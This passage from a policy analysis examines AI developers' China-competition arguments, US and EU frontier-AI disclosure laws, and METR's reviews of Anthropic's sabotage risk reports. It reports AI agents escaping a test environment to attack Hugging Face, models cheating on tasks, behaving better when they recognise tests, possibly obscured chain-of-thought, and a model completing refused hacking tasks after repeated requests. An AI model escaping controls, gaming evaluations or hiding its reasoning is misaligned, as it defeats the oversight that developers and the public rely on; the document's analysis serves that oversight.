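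Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who worked on the study behind Transformer's article, calls the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He worries that belief in the race could be self-fulfilling, with each country speeding up because it thinks the other is racing. Transformer reports that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the first line of America's AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but it shows how this could happen. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism is also narrower than "dangerous fiction" suggests, because a country can benefit from being ahead even if nobody is racing it.

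### How far China trails

Lehane's claim that the American lead is narrow is easier to check. Researchers usually measure the lead by finding when an American model first matched a new Chinese model's test scores. Many use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a stand-in for Chinese models, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure by comparing the length of the tasks each type of model can complete.

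Two estimates cover how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index to estimate the lag for the newer GLM-5.3.

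| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open-weight models, combined tests | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models, length of task | About 4.4 months |
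| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, combined tests | 93 days |

The choice of tests explains part of the spread. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, according to CAISI. DeepSeek estimates a lag of three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. For its own evaluation, CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that developers can't practise on. V4 Pro nearly matched the best American model in mathematics, but on an unpublished programming test it scored 44% against 78%. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

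The size of the lead also depends on which ability is measured. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models. Axios reported the news in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) that the model had scored 32.2% on British and American government tests of hacking, while top American models averaged 76.2%. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published it. China had not erased the lead, although the text ranking could be cited to claim that it had.

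Even one analyst's figure for one model can change within weeks. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The increase came entirely from the 29 days that had passed without a better open-weight release.

He also found that Amazon's new model Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the leading closed models. So China leads the United States by about three months among open-weight models. A developer that appeals to "America's lead" should specify which lead it means, as the WTO panel's reasoning about security interests would require.

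All these figures cover public models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the real American lead is longer than the tests show, but no outsider can measure it.

### What a three-month delay would cost

A law that made American developers stop for three months would cut a six-month lead over China to three months if Chinese developers kept their pace. The same delay would use up almost all of the 93-day lead that Raschka estimates but would leave five months of the eight-month lead that CAISI estimates.

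The result changes if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose American developers have just reached the level at which AI doubles the pace of their research, and Chinese developers will reach it in six months. The American lead is then six months of ordinary progress, meaning progress at the pace before the speed-up. With no delay, the Americans make 12 months of ordinary progress over the next six months while the Chinese make six, so the lead grows to 12. If the Americans first stop for three months, they make only six months of ordinary progress in the remaining three, and the lead is still six.

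| American pace after the speed-up | Lead after six months, no delay | Lead after six months, with a three-month delay | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Doubled | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Quadrupled | 24 | 12 | 12 |

*All figures are in months of ordinary progress.*

This is the best argument for treating even a short delay as a serious setback. But after six months the Chinese developers speed up too. At double pace, they need only six months to cover 12 months of ordinary progress, and three months to cover six. The loss from the delay is still exactly three months of calendar time. Compounding makes each month of lead more important, because the gap in what the models can do is bigger, and a country might use that gap before its rival catches up.

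The example assumes that the law stops research. If the law delayed only public release, developers could keep using the model internally, and their research lead might not shrink. The example also assumes that Chinese developers don't depend on American ones. If they learn partly by copying American developers, the halt could slow them too. At half their usual pace, and with no speed-up, they would gain only a month and a half, and the lead would fall to four and a half months instead of three.

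It isn't clear that the lead is compounding yet. CFR suggests that it may be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models. However, AISI found a narrower gap in hacking than in 2025, and Mozilla estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Both findings suggest that the gap is shrinking. But any compounding might show up first in unreleased models, and the developers who would know are also the ones asking for relief.

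### Whether the lead matters

There is a case for taking the AI race with China seriously even if China has no secret AGI project. If AI can do most of the work of improving AI, a few months' lead could become a large difference in ability. The leading country could use that advantage to break into its rival's networks, strengthen its own armed forces or outgrow its rival's economy before the rival caught up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, both published versions of this argument in 2024. Neither wanted an authoritarian state to gain such a lead, and a mistake about this might be impossible to reverse.

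A temporary lead also has benefits that are easier to document. AISI notes that the gap gives defenders time to prepare, as with Project Glasswing, before similar abilities become available without safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks but complied after the testers asked again a few times, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. A lead also makes caution easier, as the timing example shows.

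This is a serious case, and I would not expect a reviewer to dismiss it.

The competitiveness argument mainly supports measures that developers rarely request. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its models. If a few months' lead is valuable, governments should make developers protect their models better against copying and theft, which means more regulation.

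Companies that agree about the stakes of competition with China can also disagree about which policies would help the United States. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants tighter limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. Each position suits the company that holds it, and an appeal to competition isn't enough to show which is right.

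The law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead in AI can last. They argue that AI development, unlike a race, has no finish line, and that knowledge leaks quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, without explaining its methods. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. Seeing that the approach worked was enough to direct rivals' efforts. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but those leads depend more on factories and manufacturing skill than on ideas.

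Arbel and Tokson consider self-improving AI a possible source of a durable lead, but doubt it would produce one, because returns usually diminish and shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader. They expect rivals to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. That would require diminishing returns or rivals copying the leader, since a rival that merely follows the same path stays the same number of months behind. Arbel and Tokson also describe an American lead as "not qualitatively different from a lead in any other globally competitive industry", but concede that the strategic advantages of superintelligence could be enormous. Their better argument is that deploying such a system before anyone can control it would be reckless no matter who was ahead.

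The economist Paul Krugman questioned the economic side of such claims in *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession* (1994), when many Americans feared Japanese competition. Countries, unlike companies, don't go out of business when they can't compete. They are also each other's customers and suppliers, so one can grow richer without making another poorer. Krugman argued that American living standards depended overwhelmingly on America's own productivity, not on how it compared with Japan's. He warned that an obsession with competitiveness would lead to wasteful spending, protectionism and bad policy on unrelated matters.

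By this reasoning, a good Chinese model may hurt OpenAI and still help Americans. AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was less capable. An American business that needs only what the cheaper model can do benefits from having it. But Krugman was writing about living standards, and he accepted that countries also compete for power and status, where rank matters. Krugman's argument therefore weakens Lehane's appeal to "economic competitiveness" much more than Lehane's appeal to national security. Companies often use the two appeals together, so a reviewer should ask a developer which one it means.

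### Whether the gain outweighs the cost

Even a real gain in competitiveness may not justify the harm that comes with it. Arbel and Tokson accept that American superiority in AI has some value, but object to treating that value as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to medicines, chemicals and cars. They are most concerned about safety, because a race rewards speed and gives developers an excuse to neglect testing that they might otherwise do to avoid liability. If they are right, a measure that extends the American lead by a month might also make American models more dangerous, and a reviewer would have to consider both effects.

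The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traced earlier uses of the argument in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included an answer in case he was asked about breaking up Facebook, which was that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 twelve former security officials warned in a letter that competition bills would harm America's position against China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. Readers of the letter needed to know about these ties, although the ties don't make the officials wrong.

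AI Now's evidence about China is more damaging to the argument. China was fining Alibaba and Tencent under its competition law and adopting data protection rules while lobbyists were contrasting American regulation with a China that left its companies alone. China may enforce its strict laws weakly, and it may use them mainly to control its companies. Still, a developer that complains of an unequal burden should compare the rules in both countries. AI Now also points out that protecting a dominant company can weaken the country's technology industry, because smaller competitors may have better ideas.

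### What an outsider can check

| Premise | Public evidence | Private or classified evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Race | China's plans, and its companies' statements and spending | Intelligence on secret programmes and leaders' intentions |
| Stakes | How fast rivals copied earlier advances, and what public models can do | Military uses, unreleased models, and how much AI speeds up research |
| Effect | The text of the law, the price of licences, and experience with similar laws | Training data, compliance costs and development schedules |
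| Balance | Who would lose protection or income, and how much | Safety problems that the developer has not disclosed |

The classified evidence concerns the race and its military stakes, and governments hold most of it. A developer may have seen some of it, but usually knows no more about Chinese leaders' intentions than an outside specialist does. If a developer claims to know more, a reviewer should ask how it knows. The balance premise also requires a judgement about how much risk or lost income a country should accept for a longer lead, and a developer has no special authority to make that judgement.

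The company requesting a measure holds much of the evidence about its effect. OpenAI could compare models trained with and without disputed works, and Google could estimate how many weeks a state testing rule would add to a release. If the results are commercially sensitive, the companies could show them to a reviewer in confidence. Legislators have a particular reason to ask for this evidence, since the law gives companies wide protection for what they say when lobbying. They can accept for the sake of argument that China is close behind and that the lead matters, and then ask how many months the requested measure would save.

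## Disclosure duties and permitted secrecy

Until 2026, American developers largely chose what to publish about their frontier models and when. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, but some people argued that the promise did not specify when. Until Google published the results, outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

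California was the first state to make such promises a legal duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### What SB 53 requires developers to publish

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted law, which applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack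 or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

A large developer must publish:

- A frontier safety framework on ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. The developer must also follow this framework.
- Any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.
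- A transparency report for each new model, no later than its release. The report summarises the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report.

SB 53 does not count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer therefore can't exclude a danger by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers. Its framework may still take rivals into account when it sets safeguards, because the law leaves the framework's content mostly to the developer. This discretion matters because a framework can be weak. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reached that conclusion about OpenAI's framework before the law took effect.

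A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and the public can't get them through a records request. A developer also doesn't have to produce a transparency report on a model it never releases. Outsiders therefore learn least about the powerful unreleased models that worried employees at Anthropic and OpenAI.

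### False statements and the good-faith exception

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere executive who never checked the facts could still break the law.

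SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers safety justifications much better than competitiveness justifications. A developer that claimed to be withholding a model because it could cause a catastrophe, knowing that it couldn't, would probably be making such a statement. SB 53 would not apply to a developer that exaggerated how much a state law would help China, because that claim is not about catastrophic risk.

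Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. According to a California Legislature analysis, late changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception.

### What developers may redact

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

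This improves on OpenAI's half-sentence about GPT-4, which cited competition and safety together. Once a developer gives its reason for withholding something, readers can ask whether that reason fits. For example, public safety is a good reason to remove the steps for making a virus more dangerous, but a poor reason to remove the number of days the tests lasted.

But SB 53 requires a developer to justify only what it removes from a required document. The law does not require anyone to publish a model's size, training method or training data, so OpenAI could have withheld all the same details under it without justifying the omissions. A developer can also avoid redactions by writing a vaguer summary.

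Of the permitted grounds for secrecy, trade secrets best fit a company's own interests. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a separate California law on disclosing training data. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That may well be true, but it concerns the value of secrecy to xAI. SB 53 accepts commercial secrecy as legitimate, but such secrecy is not a safety measure.

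SB 53 does not require anyone to check developers' redactions. An earlier draft required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. Unless a developer lets an outside reviewer compare the redacted and full versions, the full text may be disclosed only in a lawsuit.

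*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) takes a more favourable view of the law, as a way to gather evidence for later policies while companies that understand the technology design their own safeguards. It also says that California needs better ways to check what companies report.

### New York's RAISE Act and the EU code

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53 almost word for word, including the good-faith exception and the rules on redaction.

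Some of the differences favour outside review. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, and must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new state office can make rules and may consider additional publication requirements. Large developers must also file a list of their owners, which covers everyone with a stake of at least 5% if the company is private, but only those with at least 50% if it is publicly traded.

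The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign the code. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models and fine their developers.

The code requires fuller reasons than the American laws do. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, justifying in detail why its risks are acceptable, describing the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explaining how they decided to proceed. This is close to a full safety justification with a reversal condition. However, signatories publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

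| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Reasons for going ahead with a model | Not required | Not required | Required, in a report to the regulator |
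| Commercial interests | Not required | Main owners, in a filing to the state | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Companies would have had fewer overlapping rules to follow, but Californians might have had to rely on reports that developers send confidentially to Brussels. The final law lets federal rules replace only its incident-reporting requirements, and only if the federal rules are about as strict or stricter.

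The federal government may still try to override the state laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order itself does not cancel any state law, since only a court or Congress could do that.

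### Risk information without reasons

SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish facts about risks and safeguards. It requires them to give reasons in only a few places, and how much a reader learns depends on the kind of decision.

| Decision | What SB 53 makes a large developer publish about its reasons |
|---|---|
| Withholding a model | Nothing |
| Releasing a model | Summaries of risk assessments, but not why the benefits justify the risks |
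| Weakening a commitment | A justification, if the change to its framework is material |
| Keeping information secret | A justification, if it redacts a required document |
| Seeking or opposing a law | Nothing |

Even where the law requires a justification, it sets no standard for that justification. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep absolute risk acceptable and published its reasons, but a single sentence about faster competitors might also have met the requirement.

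None of this reveals the commercial side of a decision. A developer releasing a model does not have to disclose the revenue it expects, a rival's launch date or a contract that depends on the release. New York's list of owners shows who might profit from the company as a whole, but not who gains from a particular decision.

Legislators had some grounds for requiring only risk information. Outsiders can check a test result more easily than a motive, and if developers had to give reasons, their lawyers could end up writing boilerplate. The American Enterprise Institute defends transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But the EU code shows that a regulator can ask how a company reached its decision without having to judge anyone's sincerity. New York's office could use its rule-making power to ask for something similar.

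### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes this as the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

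The framework requires additional safeguards for models with High capability, including safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal deployment. These should catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or works against their intentions. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI violated its own framework, which is illegal under SB 53.

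OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had included this explanation in its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex. It added that the model had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the opinion of its internal experts, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

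Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global tests of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary that predates the dispute, gives each side some support. Like the Midas Project, it lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability, but it adds the word "probably". So a careful outsider had found the Midas Project's reading more likely but not certain.

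OpenAI might have violated SB 53 even if it acted in good faith. The law's good-faith exception covers statements, and failing to follow a framework is a separate violation. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI did not comply with it, even if the company sincerely believed in another reading, though that belief might reduce the penalty. If OpenAI's explanation in effect changed the framework, the company may also have had to publish a revised version and a justification within 30 days.

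OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. It could not prove that the model had High cybersecurity capability, but it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. It could not reliably measure autonomy either, yet it took that lack of evidence as a reason to omit safeguards. A reviewer should ask why OpenAI was not equally cautious in both cases. The reviewer would also need to know how widely OpenAI used the model internally and how it monitored that use, which outsiders couldn't observe.

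The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced any finding since. In July, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

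### Incidents below the reporting threshold

The experts were reacting to the break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials decided the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting.

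The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. It excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, and applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Legislature narrowed some of these categories late in the process to cover only incidents that cause actual harm. The change spares officials many minor reports, but it also excludes near misses, which are often the best warning of a serious accident.

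OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. This was a notable change, since OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed. But the proposal covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information, so it might not cover an agent that escaped its controls and stayed inside OpenAI's own systems.

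Voluntary disclosure can also leave a lot out. California sued OpenAI in November under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleged that the company had acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

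The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, measures disclosure more broadly. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about how the company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company earns one point for each adequate disclosure. Some companies supplied their own information, and the researchers gathered it for the others.

IBM came first with 95 points, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The developers at the centre of most arguments about safety and competition scored much lower: Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

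The highest-scoring companies are not competing to build the most capable models, so they may lose less by being open. The total score also gives every question the same weight, so a developer could gain points for describing its data and still publish nothing that helps an outsider test its reason for a release. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular justification is true. The individual answers are more useful because they show which facts a company withholds that others publish.

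### What employees may disclose

Employees often know what a company's published documents omit, including the reasons that managers gave for a decision at the time. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, but only if four conditions hold:

- Who: the employee's job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- What: the information concerns a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules.
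- Belief: the employee has reasonable cause to think that the information shows this.
- To whom: the employee tells the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar safety role with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

The whistleblower section of California's AI law does not cover an engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job, though the state's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations. Late amendments removed protection for contractors. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises these changes for narrowing eligibility. New York's act has no section on employees.

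SB 53 gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge can halt the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on any investigation.

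Suppose a company restricted a model to cut computing costs but told the public that it did so to prevent a catastrophe. An employee who knew this could report it as a materially false statement about risk. But if the company had invented a claim about competition with China to defeat a state law, SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who revealed this.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

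On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

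The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

All three researchers probably had jobs that SB 53 covers. But METR is a private organisation, so telling it about a danger is not a protected disclosure, even though METR may understand the danger better than most officials. The researchers would have a stronger claim under SB 53 if they had also reported a specific danger or violation to a manager or the attorney general, and could show that the report contributed to their dismissal.

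OpenAI's account could be true even if the dismissals silenced useful criticism, because enforcing a genuine confidentiality rule can still discourage staff from speaking. OpenAI's records should show what it had authorised the researchers to share with METR and whether it had dismissed other employees for similar breaches. METR took part in the same conversations, so a reviewer could compare its records with OpenAI's.

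## Independent reviewers with access to unpublished evidence

California requires developers to justify their redactions but does not assign anyone to read the unredacted text. Some developers have voluntarily let outsiders read it. The evaluator METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments in this way since 2025. Its published reviews show what outsiders can learn from unpublished evidence and how much they still have to take on trust.

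### METR's review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6

On 10 February 2026, shortly after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model. The report uses "sabotage" to mean a model exploiting its position inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It examines eight routes to such harm, including hidden weaknesses in code, poisoned training data for future models and manipulated government decisions. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible".

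METR began its official review the next day. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave a small team:

- the full report, including five passages missing from the public version
- a draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team
- answers to more than two dozen questions, some after several exchanges in a shared Slack channel.

METR graded the main claims in Anthropic's report by whether the report gave enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It called problems "significant" if they made a claim meaningfully uncertain and "critical" if they were likely to change the report's main conclusion. It found no critical problems and judged the information sufficient throughout, but it graded the reasoning lower.

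| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals | Significant problems | Mostly agrees |
| Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Significant problems | Uncertain |
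| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious sabotage very difficult | Significant problems | Agrees |
| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Significant problems | Agrees |

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how often Opus 4.6 did this or how much it mattered. METR also saw misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed. In one set of software tasks, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR looked for cheating differently in the two models. An assessment that missed minor misbehaviour could also have missed something worse. METR recommended that some tests never be used to improve the model, because a developer can train a model to pass a particular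 test without making it safer in general.

The other major disagreement was about what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none believed better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five and then counted them all as answering no. METR could not tell how much the follow-up had pressured them.

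Some of the unpublished evidence reassured METR. Anthropic had used an AI model to check whether its training tasks rewarded the pursuit of power, and the check had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic explained privately that people had looked at the unchecked tasks and found nothing more worrying there. Anthropic also admitted privately that its experiment on covert sabotage had flaws, which probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in the other experiments.

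### The five redactions and the date of publication

Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought one of the four contained commercially sensitive information, as Anthropic had also indicated, but no intellectual property. It would have labelled the public safety redaction "public safety and operational security". METR judged that disclosing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could safely publish some of the information in one passage.

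This result is fairly favorable to Anthropic, but it covers only the passages the company wrote into the report and then removed. METR did not judge whether the report should have included the other facts that Anthropic shared privately.

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on 25 February. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant and six minor criticisms. For example, the earlier version of the review found "significant" problems with the reasoning behind the claim about training, while the updated version rates that reasoning "sufficient". METR published both versions on 12 March, so readers can see what changed in response to criticism. It recommended that readers use the earlier version, which judges the report as METR first received it.

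By then, Opus 4.6 had been on sale for more than a month. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without those weeks of public use, which had brought no major incidents. This evidence was reasonable to use in March, but it did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so a reviewer judging the release decision would have to set it aside. METR's agreement is therefore stronger support for the claim that Opus 4.6 was low-risk than for Anthropic's decision to release it when it did.

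### What METR asked in the 2025 pilot

METR first tried this kind of review in 2025, on a report about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the questioning in unusual detail. METR began with an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its review would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one with a brief explanation. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would conceal a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

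It then asked for more detail on five subjects:

- how Anthropic checked the accuracy of the systems that monitor its models
- a "deceptive AI" persona seen in early versions of the model, and what Anthropic had done about it
- how Anthropic estimated the increase in computing power between models
- whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

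The question about written reasoning mattered most. Developers read a model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, for signs that it is planning something harmful. This reasoning is less useful if training has rewarded the model for making it look harmless. Anthropic first answered that the pressure from training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may have been an honest mistake, but Anthropic corrected it because an outside reviewer knew what to ask and followed up.

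METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR completed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's. The method is good, but one interview is a weak check on a large company. METR had no direct way to verify the estimates of computing power.

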